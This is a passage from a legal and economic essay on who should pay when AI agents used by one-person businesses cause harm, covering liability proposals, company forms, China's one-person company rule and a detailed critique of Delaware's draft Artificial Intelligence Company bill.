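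He also finds that both kinds of requirement tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who know about the risk will pay less or buy elsewhere. The cyclist was a customer, but he could not have known how often the shop's agent gave bad advice, so this argument is weak for AI agents.

#### Making the supplier pay the shortfall

The model developer or application provider could be liable for whatever the founder can't pay. If the harm came to $200,000, a founder with $30,000 would pay that amount and the supplier would owe the remaining $170,000. The supplier would then have a strong reason to insist on the precaution, which cuts its expected payment from $8,500 to $1,700.

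Making a supplier cover a founder's shortfall helps only if the supplier can observe or control how the founder uses the agent. The application provider often can, because it designs the settings and can refuse to run an agent that has no spending limit. A model developer that only receives text from another company's product usually can't. If it has to pay anyway, it will raise its price for careful and careless customers alike. On economic grounds, the application provider should therefore be the first to cover the shortfall.

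Many American courts already do something similar under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything from any defendant who was partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who is 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss. She can collect $99,000 from a rich defendant who is also 1% to blame, even though a poorer defendant is 98% to blame. Courts in other states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the victim bears whatever an insolvent founder owes.

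Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two cases from a set of four that included one about lost data. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI. After learning that software can't be legally at fault, they moved that blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the measure used. Jurors may therefore put more of the loss on a founder than her conduct deserves, even though she is often the party least able to pay.

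The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. That would help the cyclist if the founder had no money and the provider had also been careless. But if the provider were bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the founder could owe all the damages despite bearing only a small share of the fault.

### Testing the main proposals on a one-person business

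*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes objective standards under which the shop would owe the cyclist the same care as a shop with a human assistant. Designers would have their own duties to test and update their systems and to reduce known risks.

This is fair to a careful founder, who normally owes nothing if she did what a reasonable shop would do. Ayres and Balkin also expect that users may one day be able to rely on well-designed models without checking everything, which could lighten her burden. But their proposal doesn't solve the problem of an owner who can't pay, because under negligence the owner with $30,000 still saves only $1,500 by taking the $2,000 precaution.

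Some claims, such as fraud, normally require intent. Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional, without making the software a legal person. Under either approach, if a founder's agent sent invoices for work nobody had ordered, a court might treat the false bills as deliberate even though she knew nothing about them. That seems harsh if she had taken reasonable precautions.

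Anat Lior would make the business vicariously liable for its agent, as employers are for employees. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several similar proposals. Employer liability makes economic sense largely because an employer is usually richer than the employee and can supervise him. A one-person business has no richer employer, so the claim reaches only the founder. This strict liability could even lead to less care than a negligence rule. An owner with $45,000 would take the precaution under negligence but skip it under strict liability. The employer analogy is more convincing for a provider that runs the agent on its own servers and can change how the agent behaves.

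Profit sharing can motivate a human agent to work well, but Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that software doesn't value money for its own sake and often fails from a lack of competence rather than motivation. Liability therefore has to influence the people behind the agent. Kolt would allocate it according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. He also warns against excusing an operator because its agent acted autonomously, since that would reward businesses for not controlling their agents.

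Kolt's two criteria can point to different parties. The founder was best placed to stop the brake order but may be least able to pay for a serious injury. A model developer may have plenty of money but no influence over a shop's refund policy. Adding resources as a criterion helps victims, but it encourages care only if the party with the money can also reduce the risk. For most of the shop's incidents, the application provider meets both criteria reasonably well.

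O'Keefe and colleagues would rely less on lawsuits and instead require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws. They point out that liability is a weak deterrent when a defendant can't pay. They also think developers could meet such requirements in advance more easily than ordinary users could, because developers are few and can absorb the cost. This suits solo founders, who would get a safer product without inspecting it. However, they argue most strongly for requirements on agents that governments use, and are unsure what should be required of private businesses.

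A law-following agent would probably have refused to send strangers invoices for work they had not ordered. It would not necessarily have prevented the shop's incidents, because ordering too many brake sets or deleting the owner's own records is usually a mistake rather than a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a founder could be allowed to cancel a bad contract if a supplier's agent used unlawful tricks to get her to sign it.

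Other scholars want developers to pay without proof of fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes David Vladeck's argument that strict liability may be the only stable rule once machines no longer behave like agents under a principal's control. The paper instead argues for examining how the person and the software worked together, but says strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is truly missing. It also says missing evidence should count against a developer or deployer that controlled the logs. When a founder uses an agent by subscription, the provider will often control them.

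Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion without using economics. He argues that each party chooses whether to accept what the previous one offers, so ultimate responsibility lies with the agent's owner, who is last in the chain. This argument fits a founder who connects an agent to her database and ignores a warning. It is less persuasive when the product acts without letting her approve or refuse anything. Even if she made the final choice, she may not have been the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

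*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would have courts map how each person and system contributed and then divide the blame, instead of choosing one party in advance. That should be accurate, but mapping several companies' software would cost far more than most small claims are worth. The paper also mentions a Roman rule that could suit small businesses better. A master who let a slave trade with a separate fund was normally liable only up to the fund's value, but he was liable for the full amount if he had ordered the deal. Similarly, a founder could give her agent £1,000 and owe no more than that for its unauthorised purchases. Suppliers would need to know about the limit, and the fund would be of little use to the injured cyclist.

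### Objections to liability for developers and founders

The main objection to making developers pay is that they can't see each use, so they can't adjust their prices to its risk. A model developer doesn't know, for example, that a particular shop lets its agent answer questions about brakes. But a developer can reduce many risks without knowing about each customer, for instance by testing how often its model deletes files it should keep. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape a negligence claim just because the exact way its agent injured someone was new or obscure. That seems right if the developer already knew about that type of failure. The developer has a much better excuse if the cause was an access key that a founder left in the wrong folder.

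Founders can't inspect a model and have almost no way to find its hidden faults, so making them pay for those faults would not encourage useful care. But they can choose what the agent may access, how much it may spend and whether it needs approval. It therefore makes economic sense to hold founders responsible for those choices and suppliers responsible for faults that founders could not have found. Some cases would still be difficult. For example, a wrong deletion usually involves both a bad decision by the model and permission to delete.

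Heavy liability can also favour large firms. If safety testing and legal advice cost every agent company $200,000 a year, a provider with 100,000 customers would have to charge each of them $2 a year to cover this, and a solo founder with 100 customers would have to charge $2,000. She would probably have to close or work for the larger company. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by letting small providers rely on tests the model developer has already done.

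Light liability leaves more victims uncompensated. If the founder has $30,000 and the cyclist's injuries cost $200,000, the cyclist recovers at most 15% of his loss unless an insurer or another company pays the rest. His own health insurance might cover the treatment, and insuring victims directly can be cheaper than suing. But victim insurance gives neither the founder nor her suppliers a reason to prevent the next injury. For serious injuries, insurance based on the agent's actual settings, with the application provider liable for any shortfall, seems better than relying on the founder's assets. For a mistaken order or a small refund, such a scheme would probably cost more to run than the harm it prevented.

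## Company forms for one-person and AI-run businesses

Limited liability normally protects the founder's house and savings if her company can't pay for the brake sets. The House of Lords confirmed in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) that this holds even when one person is effectively the whole business. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which his wife and five children each held one share and he held the rest. When the company failed, its creditors could not make him pay its debts.

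The protection a company gives its founder depends on whose name is on the contract. If her AI agent orders stock through an account in her own name and never mentions the company, the supplier can usually treat her as the buyer. Using her own name can also weaken a claim against the agent's provider. If she subscribed on a personal plan and the agent deleted her company's order database, the provider's contract is probably with her, so it could argue that its customer lost nothing.

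### Liability for her own carelessness

A company doesn't protect its owner from claims over wrongs she commits herself. The cyclist could sue the founder as well as her company, arguing that she personally let the agent give advice on fitting brakes without testing it.

English courts protect owners better when the victim has lost only money. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), two people opened a health-food shop after a small company gave them over-optimistic profit forecasts. When both the shop and the company failed, they sued the man who ran the company. He won because he had never taken personal responsibility towards them for the forecasts. Similarly, a customer who loses money on bad advice from a shop's AI agent would usually have a claim only against the company that runs the shop.

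Courts are more willing to hold an owner liable for an injury. In *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986), a resident of a California condominium complex installed outdoor lights after a burglary, and the directors of the owners' association ordered her to stop using them. An intruder attacked her that night. The state's Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, because directors can be liable if they should have known about a danger they controlled and carelessly did nothing about it. A one-person company has only one director, so a victim doesn't have to work out which director was responsible, as they would in a large company.

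A standard American general liability policy covers a company's officers as well as the company, so the insurer would normally defend the founder too, unless the policy has an AI exclusion.

### Guarantees and courts that disregard the company

Many founders give up part of their protection by signing a personal guarantee, a promise to pay if the company doesn't. Banks, landlords and card issuers often ask for one, as do some suppliers before they sell on credit. If the founder has guaranteed everything the shop owes its parts supplier, she has also guaranteed the agent's order for 1,000 brake sets. A £5,000 limit on the guarantee would cap her loss. She should probably look for her old guarantees before she lets any agent buy on credit.

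A court can also disregard the company and make its owner pay, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Judges commonly consider whether the owner mixed her money with the company's, ignored its formalities or gave it too little capital. In *Kinney Shoe v. Polan* (1991), a man rented a building through a company that had no bank account and no capital, and a federal appeals court made him pay its unpaid rent. But in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court ruled that a taxi company's owner was not liable to an injured pedestrian merely because the company had only two cabs and the minimum insurance.

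Barnard and Oh write on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog that the doctrine "lacks coherence and consistency" and that nobody knows when or why a court might apply it.

English courts are much less willing to pierce the veil. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have done so only when someone uses a company to evade a legal duty that she already has. The founder formed her company long before the agent's mistakes, so this risk is small. The rule on wrongful trading is a bigger risk for her. If the brake order leaves the company with no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency and she lets the agent keep buying stock, a court can order her to contribute to the company's debts.

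An AI agent could make a founder's position worse by mixing her money with the company's. If her personal card and the company's card are both saved in the browser the agent uses, it may pay with either. It is safest to give the agent access only to the company's accounts.

### One-person companies in China

In England and the United States, a creditor who wants to hold a shareholder liable for a company's debts has to prove the grounds for doing so. In China, however, Article 23 of the Company Law makes the sole shareholder of a one-person company jointly liable for its debts unless she proves that the company's assets are separate from her own.

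Suppose a one-person company in Hangzhou owes a supplier 200,000 yuan but has only 50,000. The owner could owe the remaining 150,000 yuan herself if she can't show which money was hers and which was the company's. The supplier doesn't need any evidence about how she ran her finances. If customers have been paying into her personal account and her AI agent has used that account to buy advertising, she may be unable to separate the two. Audited accounts are her best protection, but an owner who uses AI instead of staff may not have kept the records an auditor needs.

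Chinese local governments are encouraging businesses run by one person with AI tools, which officials call one-person companies (OPCs). Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University, points out that official documents use the term inconsistently, and some include sole proprietorships and household businesses, whose owners have unlimited liability. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog, *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), he argues that calling a business an OPC doesn't give its owner limited liability, and that a properly registered company should not lose limited liability merely because one person runs it with AI.

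Liu proposes that courts first identify the business behind a transaction by looking at its registration, how it presented itself, where the money went and who controlled the software. They would then apply the liability rules for that kind of business. This order makes sense when a founder runs three ventures with one agent, because a customer may not know which venture they dealt with.

The company that deploys the AI and benefits from it would normally be responsible for what the AI does. Liu proposes stricter duties of care and record-keeping for more autonomous AI. He recommends that a person confirm important decisions, that the owner be able to take over in an emergency, and that records link each payment to the software's action and the authority for it. These records could also help with the burden of proof by showing whether the company's money paid for the company's purchases.

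### Software in control of a company

Some American scholars have asked whether a company needs a human in charge at all. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to put software in control of a limited liability company (LLC), the usual American form for a small business. A person forms the LLC and signs an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a program decides. The person then leaves, so the LLC has no members. The program would control the LLC, which is a legal person, without becoming a legal person itself. Where the law would dissolve an LLC without members, two LLCs could own each other.

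Lynn LoPucki agreed in 2018 that existing law probably allowed this, but thought it was dangerous. He argued that criminals could use such companies and that states competing for company fees would have little reason to stop them. Other scholars doubted that judges would accept the technique, and it remains untested in court. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said in 2025 that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because state law requires "human touches", according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*.

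A solo founder might want software to manage her company while she keeps ownership and the profits. Since 2021, Wyoming has let the members of some LLCs leave management to blockchain-based software. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses using this form for a company whose AI would produce inventions, but says it is uncertain whether this would work.

Arbel et al. (2026) propose a similar "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold its own property and others could sue it, so each action would be traceable to a human owner. They also expect the AIs in charge to respond to the threat of liability, because they would protect the money they need for their goals. Kolt's doubt that financial incentives work on software applies here too, but the link to an owner is useful even if they don't.

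### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

The most detailed proposal is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. An agent like the one at Andon Market could then be the manager in law as well as in practice. At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from particular rules.

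The AI agent would be the AIC's legal agent. To avoid the usual objection that software isn't a person, the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when it acts as manager. The agent would have to document each of its actions in a signed record.

Under Section 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. For an agent built on a large language model, that could include much of the law and much of what brake makers have published. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could foresee.

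These presumptions would make some claims against an AIC much easier. An AIC sued for fraud could hardly reply that software has no intentions. An AIC that ordered 1,000 brake sets would also find it harder to cancel the order for mistake, because the court would presume that the agent meant to order 1,000. The AIC might rebut this with a written instruction to buy 100, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

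#### When the member would have to pay

Under section 81-303, the member would not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member, as in any limited company. The section would also protect the member against arguments that the AIC was just the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the act in question took place. Without adequate capital, a claimant would still have to prove one of those arguments, but that might be fairly easy when one owner has set up software to run a company.

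Even with enough capital, the member would be liable in two situations:

- it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law"; or
- it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

Both exceptions are broader than they appear. A violation is willful if whoever committed it "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so carelessness is enough. It's also unclear whose knowledge counts. If the agent's does, the presumption about training could make almost any breach willful. A court would probably read the word "used" to require some fault by the member, but the drafters should state that requirement explicitly.

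An ordinary Delaware LLC can state that its purpose is any lawful business. An AIC would need a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, and an agent that finds a new way to make money could easily go beyond it. An owner who never reads the logs might then be liable because reading them would have revealed the new business. Section 81-302 also preserves claims based on the member's own conduct.

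### Whether the duty to add capital undoes limited liability

The member must put in enough cash at the start and, under section 81-402, add more whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. Section 81-403 lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, and the draft gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC has $80,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and no debts. Its agent then causes another business a loss, and a court awards that business $200,000.

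| Part of the capital test | Before the loss | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Can continue as a going concern | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has enough capital for its business | Probably | No |
| Can pay its debts on time | Yes | No |
| Assets exceed liabilities plus the minimum | Yes: $80,000 against $50,000 | No: $80,000 against $250,000 |
| Cash at least equals the minimum | Yes: $60,000 | Yes, until it starts to pay |

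The AIC now needs just over $170,000 more. If the creditor can make the member contribute that amount, the AIC can pay the whole judgment and still have its $50,000 reserve. The member would then have borne the full $200,000. The owner of an ordinary LLC in the same position would have lost $80,000, and the creditor would not have recovered the other $120,000.

The member has a good argument against this result. Under section 81-303, it isn't liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and that wording seems to cover a forced contribution. The creditor would answer that the duty to add capital is the member's own obligation, not a debt of the AIC. The definition of adequate capital also includes contingent liabilities (debts that may or may not arise), which would be odd if the duty ended at the first large claim.

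The creditor's reading fits the text slightly better, but it's hard to believe the drafters wanted it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that, as with any limited liability company, the aim was to ensure that owners were "not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity". The drafters could settle the question with one sentence, for example by limiting each top-up to the minimum capital.

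The extra protection depends on the AIC's capital when the agent acts. An agent can repeat an error forty times in an afternoon, and the first error may create a contingent liability large enough to leave the AIC short of capital. The member could then lack the extra protection for the other thirty-nine errors before anyone notices the first. The draft doesn't explain how to value such a liability when the claim may never succeed.

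The AIC must also indemnify its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits as a member, and the exceptions don't mention the duty to add capital. If a creditor forces the member to pay in $170,000, the member could perhaps claim the money back from the AIC, which would leave the AIC short of capital again. A court would presumably reject that claim, but the drafters should close this gap too.

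An AIC may buy insurance, but the policy doesn't count towards the cash requirement. Under a $50,000 test, an AIC with $1 million of cover and $10,000 in the bank would fail, while an uninsured AIC with $60,000 could pass. The test should favour the insured AIC if, as Shavell's model implies, insurance works better than minimum capital when insurers can check an owner's precautions. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that a company with no human in control may be an entirely new challenge for insurers of directors and officers.

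### What a solo founder would need to do first

The AIC chapter lets an individual be the member, but the sandbox admits only entities organised under Delaware law, and the sandbox rules take priority. Neither the bicycle-shop founder nor her existing English company would qualify, so she would have to form a Delaware LLC or corporation. The new entity would apply to the sandbox and, if a committee approved it, form the AIC and become its member.

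The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised and that the AIC will be too. If the same $50,000 minimum applies to both, the owner would need $100,000 in cash across the two. An owner with $30,000 could not take part. The owner would also pay an application fee and a $1,000 annual tax for the AIC, compared with a $300 annual tax for an ordinary Delaware LLC.

The LLC would restore most of the protection that the top-up duty takes away. A creditor could demand more capital from the LLC but normally not from the founder, so the founder would normally risk only what the two companies own. But she could already run an agent through a single LLC, for which Delaware sets no minimum capital. For most solo founders, an AIC would put more money at risk and offer little extra protection.

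This could change if the trial succeeds. Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into Delaware's permanent law. If lawmakers did that without changing the text, an individual could become a member directly. That member would risk her savings and her home if the creditor's reading of the top-up duty is correct.

The shop would also have little use for an AIC during the trial. Participants may test their agents only with other entities, a term that excludes individuals. The shop's agent could buy brakes from a supplier's company but couldn't sell a chain to a cyclist. Before each new business relationship, it would have to explain that the test is temporary, Delaware doesn't endorse it, and any dispute must go to the state's Court of Chancery.

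A founder who subscribes to an agent might not be able to complete the paperwork, because the operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and the provider may not disclose that information. She must also be able to shut the agent down. The trial seems better suited to a company that builds agents and sells their services to other businesses, especially if it wants an exemption from a licensing rule.

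### The case for the AIC and the objections

Supporters mainly argue that businesses already use autonomous software and that the law should give each victim a clear defendant. In their Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a separate company makes an agent's conduct traceable and ties capital to liability. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay has a commercial interest in the proposal because his company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework. Gervais and Nay (2023) had earlier argued that AI should be subject to at least all the laws that apply to humans.

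In most of the disputes that have reached a court, the claimant could identify a business that had deployed the software, and the harder problem was whether it could pay. Capital requirements and the signed record of each action could help with that. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, overstated the problem when he told a meeting in June that nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

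Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the same meeting that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues. This resembles the competition for fees between states that LoPucki warned about, although Delaware proposes to supervise AI-run companies rather than ignore them.

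Critics disagree about how much protection the draft gives. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Lipton may have a point because the top-up duty threatens the member's protection, and Baker may have one because the member can itself be a limited company with little money.

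That possibility matters most to victims. The applicant must prove its capital when it applies, but afterwards only the AIC has to maintain capital. If the member later spends its own money, a creditor's right to demand more capital is worth very little. A large company could shield its own assets by setting up a subsidiary as the member, much as some companies already give risky work to contractors that could never pay for the harm.

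People outside the transaction would be in the weakest position. A supplier learns about the liability shield beforehand and can refuse to deal or ask for payment in advance, but someone whose website the agent damages has no chance to do either. However, the sandbox leaves consumer-protection and criminal law in force and doesn't excuse participants from civil damages.

Confidentiality makes it harder to judge the risk. Records that participants submit to the state, including reports on how tests went, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share complaints with other agencies, but a participant generally couldn't reveal them to the public. A supplier might therefore never learn that the same agent had placed a dozen mistaken orders elsewhere. The committee must publish a final report, but only after the trial ends. The draft doesn't appear to stop a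 victim from demanding the AIC's own records, but the victim would have to sue first.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer was concerned that the plan could let owners and investors escape liability, and he warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer will soon lose the chair to the Democrat Robert Garcia (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*), and Garcia may not continue the inquiry.

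No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The General Assembly is likely to consider it in 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. The act would expire three years after enactment unless lawmakers extended it.
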